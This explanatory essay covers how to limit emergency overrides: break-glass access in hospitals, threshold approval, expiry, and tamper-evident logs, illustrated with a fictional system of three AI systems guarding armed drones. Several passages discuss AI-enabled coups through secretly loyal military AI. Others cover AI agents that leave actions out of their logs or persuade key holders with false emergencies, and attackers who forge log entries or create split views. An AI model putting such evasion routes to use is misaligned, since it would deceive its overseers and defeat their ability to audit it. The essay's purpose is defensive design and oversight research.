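# Limiting emergency overrides: expiry, shared authorization, ratification and audit

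## What an emergency override is and why it needs limits

An emergency override is a power to act despite a rule that would normally block the action. Hospitals let doctors open the record of an unconscious patient who never gave consent. Some constitutions allow presidents to rule by decree during an invasion. NIST, the US standards institute, includes an "audited override" in its catalogue of security controls for computer systems. It says an organization may need one when an event threatens human life or the organization's ability to carry out critical missions.

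Some overrides bypass an agreement rule, which says that several independent AI systems or people must agree to an action before anyone takes it. Designers adopt these rules because any single decision-maker may be mistaken, corrupt or hacked. Such an override gives the decision back to one decision-maker, usually when the stakes are highest and there is the least time for checking.

### Three AI systems and a commander

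Suppose three AI systems from different vendors guard a country's armed drones. Each system examines every proposed strike, and two of the three must agree before a drone may use force. In an emergency, a commander may override them. The example is fictional, but armed forces are moving towards it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on guidance for a new US command, issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

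Military documents often use "override" in a different sense. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, an operator overrides a weapon by stopping it. The commander's override in the drone example does the opposite, allowing force to go ahead after the AI systems have refused.

An illustrative calculation shows how much an override can weaken the agreement rule. Suppose a strike should not happen, and each of the three AI systems wrongly approves it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least two approve is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 0.03% for *p* = 1%. If the commander also wrongly overrides a refusal 1% of the time, the chance of a wrongful strike rises to about 1.03%, nearly all of it due to the override. Making the AI systems ten times as reliable would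 reduce the total only to 1.00%, whereas halving the commander's error rate would reduce it to 0.53%. More generally, when an override is much easier to misuse than the agreement rule is to defeat, improving the AI systems adds almost no safety.

Deliberate attackers make the problem worse because they choose the weakest route. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things*, a 2018 work on networked devices, gives the example of a house that unlocks its doors for firefighters, which lets in a burglar who can fake a fire. Similarly, someone who can fake an attack on the country, or persuade the commander that one is under way, doesn't have to fool any of the three AI systems.

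The American directive contains an override of this kind, although it covers the approval of weapons and not of individual strikes. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. "In cases of urgent military need", any one of the four officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirement. A request from one official and the agreement of the Deputy Secretary, who outranks the under secretaries, can thus replace approval by three officials. The waiver paragraph does not define urgency or set an end date. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes".

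Congress has since added a limit in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver and give its rationale, the weapon it covers and its expected duration. The committees get no vote, so the waiver stands even if they object. The requirement also covers any successor to the directive. This matters because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

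### What it would cost to have no override

Abolishing the override would close the gap, but some justified strikes would then be blocked, especially when AI systems fail. Suppose that each system wrongly refuses a justified strike 5% of the time, again independently. With all three running, the agreement rule blocks about 0.7% of justified strikes. If one system fails, both of the others must agree, and the rule blocks nearly 10%. If two fail, the drones cannot fire at all, so a software fault could leave the country without its defence.

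Independence is also the assumption most likely to fail in a war. The directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure, and any of these could affect all three AI systems at once. An enemy who learned how to provoke false refusals could ground the drones without attacking them. A vendor that could switch off its model would also hold part of a veto. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reported that the American government has already acted against this possibility with the June 2026 memorandum, which bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed.

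NIST recommends two-person control for sensitive commands, but asks organizations to weigh its risks where public safety depends on an immediate response. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that would require autonomous weapons to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how they select targets. Manual control would probably be used more often to stop a weapon than to fire it, but the drafters evidently did not want machines to make the final decision without human control. The practical task is to limit the override while keeping it usable in an emergency.

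### The life of an override

An override has seven stages, and each tool for limiting overrides acts at a specific stage. The table shows the stages of a single override by the drone commander, with invented times.

| Stage | In the drone example | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Request | At 02:00 the commander declares that an attack is under way and that the AI systems are wrongly refusing to respond | Break-glass access: the system grants emergency access at once on the user's own claim of need, then people check the record |
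| Authorization | Two of three named officers confirm the request | Threshold approval (m-of-n): at least m of n named people must approve |
| Action | The drones fire, but only inside a fixed area | Limits on scope |
| Record | The system stores who asked, who approved and what the drones did | Tamper-evident log: a record built to reveal later changes or deletions, though it cannot prevent them |
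| Expiry | At 02:00 the next day the power lapses unless the officers renew it | Time limit; for powers written into law, a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless someone acts to renew it |
| Ratification | Within three days the legislature or a court must approve any renewed override, or it stops | Ratification |
| Review | An outside inspector examines the strike and can expose, correct or punish misuse | Post hoc review |

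Real systems merge or reorder these stages. Pure break-glass access has no separate authorization stage because the request alone is enough. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design for health records that grants emergency access based on verified evidence of an emergency and releases only the smallest set of relevant records. This protects patients better than accepting an unverified claim of need, but the added verification step can fail during a life-threatening emergency.

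One use of an override can expire while the capability itself remains. For example, the commander's authority to fire may lapse after a day while the firing button stays in place. NIST calls for emergency accounts to shut off automatically after a fixed period, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator", but it exempts accounts of last resort, which stay available indefinitely for situations such as a network outage.

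When an override requires ratification, the default on silence determines whether it ends or continues if the body that should approve it does nothing. In South Korea in 2024, martial law would have continued, because it stood until the National Assembly voted against it. This default matters most when the person using the override can keep the approving body from meeting.

How much expiry, ratification and review can achieve depends on what the override permits. Nobody can recall a missile, so these limits cannot help the people killed by a first strike. They can prevent a second strike, and they may deter the first if the commander expects them to be enforced. Surveillance of a city does its harm over weeks, so ending it on the third day prevents most of that harm.

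### Four people a limit must stop

A careless user means well but overrides the system when they shouldn't. A commander might misread a radar track, or might override out of habit after seeing so many false refusals. Any one of a confirmation screen, a second officer, or the knowledge that somebody will read the log may be enough to prevent this.

Lone insiders know what they are doing and are authorized to log in, but they have no accomplices. Threshold approval works well against them because it forces them to recruit or deceive someone. NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder and monitoring accounts for use at unusual hours or from unusual places.

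The software cannot distinguish an outsider with stolen credentials from the commander. Punishment after the event then threatens the commander instead of the intruder, who may be abroad. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), a paper on access to sensitive data, argues that emergency accounts with permanent powers often help to cause the incidents they exist to fix, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker used an account with this type of elevated access. It recommends accounts that hold no powers until several people approve a temporary grant, and that alert the security team as soon as anyone activates them. An outsider can also attack the emergency system without a password. The 2018 work on networked devices describes an attacker who sets off false alarms until the administrator concludes that the system is faulty and turns the emergency responses off.

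The head of the organization is the hardest to stop, because most limits rely on people whom the head can promote, dismiss or command. If the president appoints all three confirming officers, a two-of-three rule may amount to one vote. An inspector who reports to the president, or a log on a server that the president's staff run, may be just as weak a check. These limits depend on independence, meaning how hard it is for anyone to capture, deceive or command the approvers or reviewers together. Adding more approvers or reviewers does not by itself increase independence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names three groups who might take over the AI systems that control a military: a country's enemies, people at the companies that build the systems, and those already in political power.

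AI makes this last danger worse, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, explains why. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse illegal orders, and the report treats that refusal as a crucial check throughout history. AI systems that replace those people could be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to whoever built them. A few people might also gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI. The report describes one route to a coup as a "flawed command structure", in which military AI gives undue weight to one individual's orders. It expects such designs to escape notice most easily in a crisis, when AI is deployed quickly and with less scrutiny. An unlimited override would deliberately build that flaw into the drone system, and the commander would have no soldiers to persuade. The report's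 proposed remedies include using several AI providers and requiring approval from several senior officials, with a possible judicial veto. The drone example already has several providers, but the override lets the commander ignore all of them. The report relies on reasoning and invented scenarios, and it assumes AI well beyond what existed in early 2025. It does not assume a fully automated army, however, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. It also concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but it places some hope in the possibility that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when little stands in their way.

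### What it means for a limit to work

A limit on an override works if it reduces misuse, brings the remaining misuse to light sooner and makes overrides end on time, with little loss of legitimate use. A country that abolished the commander's override would meet the first three conditions, since there would be no override to misuse or to expire, but it would be defenceless whenever two AI systems failed. The U.S. Department of Defense makes a similar point in its glossary, where minimizing failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

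Misuse is hard to measure separately from detection. When an organization installs a better log, recorded misuse may rise while actual misuse falls, because reviewers now see what they used to miss. Overrides that are rarely needed are also hard to evaluate. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo its senior review. There had therefore been no required review to waive, so the absence of recorded problems in those years is not evidence that the waiver was safe. A limit may also stop one kind of misuser but not another, so a claim that it works means little unless it specifies whom the limit stopped.

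The best evidence comes from a controlled trial, in which researchers assign a limit to some users at random and compare them with the rest. A before-and-after comparison within one organization is weaker, because something else, such as the staff or the software, may have changed at the same time. Cross-country statistics can cover powers that researchers could not experiment with, but countries with strict emergency clauses may also have stronger courts and older democracies, and it is hard to tell which of these caused the result. A single case can prove that a limit can hold or fail, but not how often it does. Argument alone is the weakest evidence, except for mathematical proof. A proof that altering a log will leave detectable evidence is as good as its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether an inspector will check the log.

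Evidence tends to be weaker for the more dangerous overrides. A hospital can randomly assign warning screens to its nurses, but nobody can run such a trial on presidents' use of martial law. Trials are therefore most informative about careless users, while evidence about heads of government has to come largely from country statistics and single cases.

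## Break-glass access: act first, explain afterwards

Break-glass access is named after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass, which anyone can reach but nobody can use unnoticed. Hospitals adopted the idea early because a doctor who cannot open a patient's record may give the wrong treatment. Lillian Røstad argued in her doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), that in a crisis the availability of information takes precedence over privacy. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian thesis on access to patient records, also credits her with the point that most safety-critical systems refuse access when there is doubt, whereas hospitals allow it. Armed drones should refuse access when there is doubt, so their designers cannot simply copy hospital practice.

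### From the warning screen to the review queue

The São João hospital in Porto, the second largest in Portugal, introduced break-glass access in May 2009 to comply with a law on genetic information. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked. The hospital's ethics commission first named eleven doctors who could open genetic reports directly. Every other doctor had a login profile that determined whether they could override the restriction. When a doctor outside the group tried to open a genetic report, the system warned them that they lacked authorization and described the possible consequences. The doctor could then turn back, or open the report by choosing a reason from a list or typing one. The system recorded the attempt either way.

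An alert should reach someone other than the user while there is still time to intervene. Porto sent each user's superior a weekly e-mail, which is soon enough to discipline a doctor for snooping but too late to stop a commander who is firing missiles.

Emergency access should also be narrow and expire automatically. According to Hystad, Norwegian systems commonly make users retype their password, open only part of the record at a time and close it again after a set period. A badly designed override can open much more than the user asked for. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* (2014), the Norwegian Auditor General's report on four hospital trusts, describes such an override at the University Hospital of North Norway. When one employee used the general override, the patient's record also became available to other staff for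 24 hours, including staff with no part in the treatment.

Each use then goes into a queue for review, where a reviewer compares the stated reason with other evidence, such as whether the patient was in the emergency department that night. The Norwegian health sector's security code requires hospitals to follow up every use of emergency access as a deviation from normal practice. This process depends on a log that nobody can alter without being detected.

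### Who decides that there is an emergency

In the basic version, the user alone decides whether to override the normal controls. This is the fastest arrangement, and it works even when colleagues are asleep or sensors are broken. It can't stop a liar or a thief with a stolen password from getting access, so all the protection comes from the alert, the time limit and the fear of being caught.

Requiring a second person to confirm an override takes time. It also helps less against honest mistakes than against lone insiders if the second person knows only what the first has told them. An officer who hears from the commander that missiles are on their way will probably confirm the override, even if the commander has misread the radar. The second person may also fail to answer. The designer can let the override go through after, say, two minutes of silence, but then an attacker only has to act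 when nobody is at the desk.

Machines can also check for evidence of an emergency. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (March 2026), a clinician identifies the patient by a biometric scan and attaches medical devices that take readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Fixed rules translate the readings into one or more emergencies, such as a stroke, and a table lists which categories of record are relevant to each. A separate authority then signs a token that names the clinician, the patient, the permitted categories and an expiry time. The token gives access to those categories even if the patient earlier refused consent.

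Muslim and Grégoire, who designed the framework, tested it on synthetic records of 500 and 1,000 items in six simulated emergencies. It withheld between 78% of the 500-item record (for trauma) and 95.5% of the 1,000-item record (for low blood sugar). The filter is selective, but no clinicians took part in the simulation to judge whether it withheld something they needed. Under the framework's definitions, a patient whose readings match none of the listed emergencies has no relevant categories, so the token would open nothing.

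The simulation also did not include faked readings. The signing authority would have difficulty detecting them because it receives only a cryptographic digest of the readings, a short code that would change if anyone altered them later. A digest of false readings looks like any other. The framework therefore moves trust from the clinician's word to the devices and the software that interprets their readings.

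The same approach would suit drones less well than hospitals. Requiring radar to confirm an attack before the commander could override would stop a commander who had invented the attack. But if the check used the same radar as the three AI systems, it could fail along with them, just when the commander needed the override.

### How often hospitals break the glass

In the first 15 weeks at Porto, doctors outside the authorized group tried to open genetic reports 385 times. They went ahead after the warning in 208 cases (54%) and turned back in the rest. Farinha and colleagues reported that access by people outside the group had fallen to 11% of the number of available reports, from 17% in the same weeks of the previous year, when there was no warning. But the number of reports had tripled in the meantime. Converted into counts, unauthorized access rose from about 186 reports opened to 208.

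*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) followed the same system until December 2012. Doctors outside the group made 5,608 attempts and went ahead in 3,071 of them (55%). That is about 70 successful overrides a month, compared with just under 50 unauthorized viewings a month before the warning existed, although the number of reports had again grown. Nine in ten attempts to open a genetic report came from people without authorization.

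Not every withdrawal can be counted as a prevented intrusion. In the first 15 weeks, 130 people outside the group tried to open a report; 83 went ahead at least once and 98 turned back at least once, so at least 51 did both. Some may have mistaken the warning for a software error and tried again. Ferreira and colleagues suspected this of the heaviest users, and found that in 93% of withdrawals the user closed the browser window instead of pressing the button to decline.

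The reasons were of little use to a reviewer. In about 40% of overrides, users cited urgency without saying what was urgent. Of the three heaviest users, one chose urgency almost every time, another always claimed to be in the authorized group or to deserve to be, and the last typed "I asked the patient's exam" 124 times. A reviewer could at least have checked that last claim against the hospital's records of who ordered which test. But more than three years after the system went live, Ferreira and colleagues were still asking whether reviews took place, and if so how, when and by whom.

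Norwegian hospitals used overrides on a much larger scale. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital record system and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. They considered it infeasible to audit the log for misuse because it was so large and so many of the reasons were uninformative or picked from a list. In later work, which Hystad summarizes, Røstad counted one month of overrides at eight hospitals that had two kinds of override. The general override was meant for legitimate needs that the access rules had not foreseen, and staff used it 54,096 times, for about 17% of all record views. They used the emergency override 67 times. Separating the two kinds left few enough emergency overrides for someone to review them all, but a snooper could still go unnoticed among the general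 ones.

The Auditor General's report suggests that little had improved by 2014. The record systems accepted any word or character as a reason, and none of the four trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative. The Auditor General concluded that it was close to chance whether a trust discovered snooping. In two of the four, staff had also borrowed each other's logins, so the log could point to the wrong person.

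A large teaching hospital in Buenos Aires had similar trouble with the reasons staff gave. Noer Alassia, Benítez and colleagues (2015), in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, analysed 20.5 million record accesses between July 2013 and June 2014. The hospital's system allowed 85% of them without question and prompted staff to justify the rest, which works out at more than 8,000 requests a day. Of the explanations staff typed themselves, 52% were nonsense or acronyms of uncertain meaning. Free-text answers became less common in the second half of the year, and the researchers thought users might have learned to choose "patient under my care", which took only two clicks.

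These studies describe how people behave when an override is available, but none of them measured how many overrides were wrongful. Porto offers the only before-and-after comparison, from a single hospital where the number of stored reports was growing quickly. It shows that a warning makes many people hesitate, but not that break-glass access reduced misuse. Hesitation can also be harmful. In two surveys that Hystad cites, 5% and 15% of respondents said that logging had at some time kept them from reading information they should have read.

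### When the exception becomes routine

Misuse is harder to find when legitimate overrides are frequent. Suppose that the eight Norwegian hospitals together had five wrongful overrides a month (an invented figure), and that a reviewer picked cases at random and always recognized misuse. With *N* overrides in the queue, the reviewer would have to examine an average of (*N* + 1)/6 cases to find the first wrongful one. The top row of the table uses Røstad's monthly count for the emergency override, and the bottom row uses the count for the general override.

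| Overrides in a month | Average reviews to find the first misuse | Time at five minutes each | Chance that 100 reviews find any misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 11 | 1 hour | Certain, since 100 reviews cover them all |
| 1,000 | 167 | 14 hours | 41% |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 139 hours | 5% |
| 54,096 | 9,016 | 751 hours | 1% |

At the highest rate, it would take nearly five full-time reviewers to find one case a month. If misuse grew in proportion to use, the first case would be no harder to find, but reviewers with fixed time would miss more of the others. It is also optimistic to assume that they recognize misuse on sight when half the reasons are gibberish. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, considers log checks ineffective unless reviewers have guidelines on what may count as unauthorized access.

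*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, similarly found that a large hospital could not audit every override and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

Software can narrow the search for snoopers. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program scored about 7.3 million record look-ups for unusual patterns and gave 150 of them an especially high score. Managers followed up 29. That is a manageable number, but we can't tell from it how many snoopers the program missed.

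A better remedy is to make overrides rare by changing the rules that people keep overriding. About half of the Porto doctors who wrote their own reasons said they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. A hospital that considers this ordinary medical work legitimate should allow it without an override. The Buenos Aires hospital turned common reasons from its free-text answers into new access rules. It also planned to keep a separate "blue light button" for real emergencies.

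The drone commander faces the same problem on a smaller scale. At the refusal rates calculated earlier, if a force proposed 1,000 justified strikes a month, the commander would have about 7 wrongful refusals to override with all three AI systems running, and about 98 once one had failed. An inspector could study 7 strikes closely, but would have much less time for each of 98. When overrides rise, someone should therefore repair the AI systems as well as question the commander.

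### Keeping the override out of an AI agent's reach

A warning screen is a weak defence against an AI agent, which can produce a plausible reason for every request and has no career to lose. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) instead describes a design in which agents that manage cloud computing systems never hold a credential that could change anything, even in an emergency.

The design separates proposing a change from making it. For example, an agent might propose opening a port in a firewall. If a group of validators approves the proposal, a gate issues a signed certificate for exactly that change. Only a program called the broker can carry out changes. It first checks that the certificate is genuine, current, unused and not revoked, that it matches the request, and that the live system has not changed too much since the approval. If these checks pass, the broker creates a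 temporary credential, which lasts 60 seconds on one platform and 15 minutes on another, makes the change and records the outcome. In the terms used here, the validators supply the agreement rule and the broker enforces it.

To use the override, a human operator signs an emergency request. The broker carries it out if the signature is valid and a separate emergency policy allows the change. Every override raises an alert and goes into a permanent log.

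He and Yu sketch a proof that an untrusted agent cannot change the live system without a valid certificate that matches the change. The proof assumes that the broker, the signing keys and the log are trustworthy, and that agents have no access to emergency credentials. In tests of nine kinds of attack and fault, with 1,000 cases each, the prototype blocked every unauthorized change. This is good evidence that an agent could not use the override by itself, provided the organization keeps the emergency keys away from it.

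The proof does not cover the human override, and none of the nine tests involved misuse of the override. He and Yu list administrators who might attempt malicious overrides among the parties they do not trust. But nothing in the proof prevents such an administrator, or a thief with the administrator's key, from making any change that the emergency policy allows. The paper leaves that policy open, including how many people must sign and when the permission ends. It also does not prove that anyone will respond to the alert. An agent that cannot access the key might still persuade the key's holder to sign, for instance by reporting a false emergency.

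The override also has to pass through the broker, because the proof requires the live system to accept changes only from the broker. He and Yu acknowledge that a broker outage would block all the agents' changes; as they describe the override, the outage would block the human operators too. Giving operators a separate way in would solve this, but it would create a second route that somebody has to guard.

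The proof could be extended to cover part of the override. If the emergency policy required signatures from two of three named operators and ended the override after one hour, He and Yu could try to prove that no emergency change happens without those signatures or after that hour. This would show that two keys had signed, but it couldn't show that there was an emergency.

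## Logs that show when they have been altered

The proof by He and Yu assumes a trustworthy log, and the hospitals' review queues need one too. An administrator who can edit an ordinary log file can delete the line about last night's override without leaving a gap. A tamper-evident log uses a cryptographic hash function to make such edits detectable.

### Chaining entries together

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Someone who keeps only those 32 bytes can therefore tell years later whether the file has changed.

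In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows a log of the drone commander's override, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Entry | What it records | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00 Commander requests override | None | 7a1c |
| 2 | 02:01 Officers A and C confirm | 7a1c | e40b |
| 3 | 02:04 Drones fire two missiles | e40b | 93d2 |
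| 4 | 02:20 Commander ends override | 93d2 | 5f68 |

Suppose the commander's staff later change "two missiles" to "one missile". The hash of entry 3 changes from 93d2 to c817, but entry 4 still contains 93d2, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice the mismatch. The staff can fix that by writing c817 into entry 4, which changes the hash of entry 4 from 5f68 to b02e. The forged chain is then consistent, and only someone who kept the old final hash can detect the forgery. Digital signatures don't help if the staff also hold the signing key, because they can sign the new version.

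The protection therefore comes from a checkpoint that someone else holds. A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash, usually with the time and the number of entries. The holder doesn't need the log itself, so a military could keep its log secret while a court or a foreign ally held the checkpoints.

### Checking one entry among a million

Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 1 belongs to a chain of a million entries, a reader who holds the final hash must recompute every hash along the way. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the reader needs only a few of them. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, define one precisely. The software hashes each entry, combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Leaving aside some technical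 padding, with *H* as the hash function and *n* entries:

root(1…*n*) = *H*(root(1…*k*), root(*k*+1…*n*))

Here *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*, and the root of a single entry is that entry's hash. For example, seven entries split into the first four and the last three. Changing any entry changes the root, so Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes the root as a snapshot of all the records in the log.

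An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an inspector holds the root of a seven-entry log and a copy of entry 4. The log's operator sends three hashes: one for entry 3, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 7. The inspector hashes entry 4, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂(*n*) hashes per proof, which is 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million entries and 30 for a billion.

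The operator reveals hashes instead of contents, so a judge could confirm that a secret log contains one surveillance order without reading the others. Short entries need a random number attached before hashing, or the judge could guess likely texts and test them against the hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one without changing or removing anything. Suppose the inspector saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The operator sends a single hash covering entries 5 to 7, which the inspector combines with the saved root. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. The proof needs more hashes if the earlier log's length is not a power of two. For example, going from three entries to seven takes four hashes. Laurie and colleagues give an upper bound, which works out to 21 hashes for a million entries.

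Such a log can take little code to build. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added one to a working internet service in fewer than 500 lines.

### Acts that never reach the log

Hashes protect only what is in the log. If the drones fire a third missile and no software records it, every hash will still match.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm whose AI agent sends e-mails. The firm says a person approves every external e-mail. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and lists three external e-mails with attachments. The mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four from the same account.

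Zhao also proves that no amount of hashing can close this gap. Suppose that in one history an agent sends three approved e-mails, and in another it sends the same three plus a fourth that nobody approved, which it leaves out of its log. The log and any checkpoints of it are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only those must reach the same verdict in both. A careful auditor therefore cannot conclude that every e-mail had approval, because that is true only in the first history. The proof assumes only that the agent or the people running it can leave something out of the log.

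The firm's claim is easier to disprove, because it takes only one e-mail from the agent in the gateway's records with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals. Likewise, one unapproved missile disproves a commander's claim that officers confirmed every strike, but supporting the claim requires evidence that accounts for every missile. Even a discrepancy may not identify the culprit. In Zhao's example, a person might have used the agent's account to send the fourth e-mail, so the auditor has to leave open who sent it.

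One remedy is to require each action to be logged before it is taken. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway between AI agents and the tools they use. Before it allows any action, the gateway writes a record to a separate store where records can be added but not changed. If it can't reach the store, it blocks the action. Muruaga tested this by having an agent try to act while the store was down, and the gateway blocked the action.

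That test was run under favorable conditions, since the design assumes that attackers cannot break into the gateway or the store, and all the benchmarks were synthetic. The gateway also covers only the actions that pass through it, so a second route to the same tool avoids it, as when an FBI search tool bypassed logging. A record written before an action shows what the gateway permitted, which may differ from what happened. The drones might receive permission to fire two missiles and fire one, or miss. The software should therefore write another entry after the action, so that a permission with no recorded outcome stands out.

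Blocking unlogged actions would let an enemy disable the override by jamming the link between the drones and the log store. The designer could instead put a small log on each drone and copy it to the store when the link returns. The override would then work during jamming, but until the log was copied, anyone who got hold of the drone could destroy the only record. Logging could also slow the override. Muruaga reports that 99% of authorization checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, but this excludes the time needed to send the record to the store, which could take longer than the check over a satellite link.

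Browsers can enforce certificate logging in another way, by rejecting any certificate that lacks a signed timestamp from a log. An issuer can get this timestamp by submitting the certificate to the log before issuing it. A drone could similarly refuse any firing order that lacked a signed receipt from the log. As Laurie and colleagues explain, the receipt is only the log operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed time, but whoever holds it can later demand an inclusion proof. If the operator can't produce one, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke the promise.

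### Entries that were false from the start

If the commander's staff write "one missile" at 02:04, when the drones fired two, the chain will preserve the lie perfectly.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that write software. A program called a harness runs such an agent, passes its requests to other tools and records what happened. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the AI model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs.

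Unmodified software can also produce records that mislead in this way. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the unmodified harness, 19 records lacked requests that the model had made, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They relied on a language model to read the source code, but a second model from another company also found none.

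Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. In one experiment, researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people whether the altered and original versions had been tampered with. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

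A second record that the harness could not write to made alterations detectable. A separate program logged all the traffic between the harness and the AI model, along with every process that started and every file that changed. Simple software then compared the two records to find events that the harness had left out of its own record and entries that it had invented or changed. In the cleanest test, for which Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before the runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It flagged no invented or changed entries in 84 untouched records.

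They also let an AI attacker study the rules and try to insert false entries. The attacker failed whenever it wrote new text, but all 35 of its attempts to reuse a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. Allowing each logged message to support only one entry stopped the reuse attacks, though the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

The results are strong for the kind of record tested, but the runs lasted at most seven minutes and one team operated everything. The method also depends on the honesty of whoever keeps the second record. Dai and colleagues could check this for part of their second record, because the AI company had kept its own copies of all 708 exchanges with its model. Those copies matched the record exactly.

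For the drones, the second record could be the armoury's count of missiles, if the armoury doesn't report to the commander. If three missiles left the armoury and one came back, a log entry of one missile fired is false. The count can't show whether there was an attack to respond to. Checking that requires a record made close to the events, such as raw radar data on a device that the commander's staff can't reach.

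Another experiment in *Hearsay* shows why the location matters. The researchers intercepted the result of a failed software test and changed it to a pass before it reached either the AI model or the harness's record. The log of traffic with the model therefore contained the false pass. Only the log of processes, which stored the test program's own failure code, revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if someone feeds a false radar picture to the AI systems, the commander and the log at once, the log will match what the AI systems and the commander saw.

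### Missing endings and split views

Removing an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks it, but removing entries from the end doesn't. If the commander's staff delete entries 3 and 4 from the example, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, in which two officers confirm an override and nothing further happens. Muruaga points out that nobody can detect this from the chain alone and recommends publishing the latest hash regularly.

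If another party receives a checkpoint every hour, the staff have up to an hour to delete an entry without being detected. An override log should therefore send out a checkpoint as soon as anyone uses the override, and again after each action. A reader can also be deceived with a genuine but old checkpoint from before the strike. The *checkpoint format summary* (2021) from Sigsum, a project that builds public logs for digital signatures, warns that its basic scheme "helps with append-only, not freshness". The usual solution is to put a time on each checkpoint and reject any that is too old. The log must then issue new checkpoints even on days when nothing happens, and a missing one is a reason to investigate.

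A dishonest operator can also create a split view by keeping two logs, one for the military's own records that includes the strike and one for the legislature that omits it. Each log is internally consistent, so neither reader notices anything unless they compare roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can defeat their auditing methods this way, and they leave the solution outside their specification.

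Witnesses are outside parties that routinely compare a log's checkpoints. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. It doesn't read the entries, so it can witness a log whose contents are secret, but it can't tell whether the entries are true. The *tlog cosignature* specification lets readers refuse to trust a log until enough witnesses have signed its checkpoint.

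If readers require signatures from *N* of *M* witnesses, an operator who wants to maintain two conflicting logs needs *N* signatures on each. At least 2*N* − *M* witnesses must then sign both, which an honest witness would never do. If readers require three signatures from five witnesses, a single dishonest witness can be enough for a split view. If they require four, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but two broken witnesses are enough to stop new checkpoints. For an override that must work at once, the witnesses could sign in the minutes after the action, though this leaves a short period in which a split view is possible.

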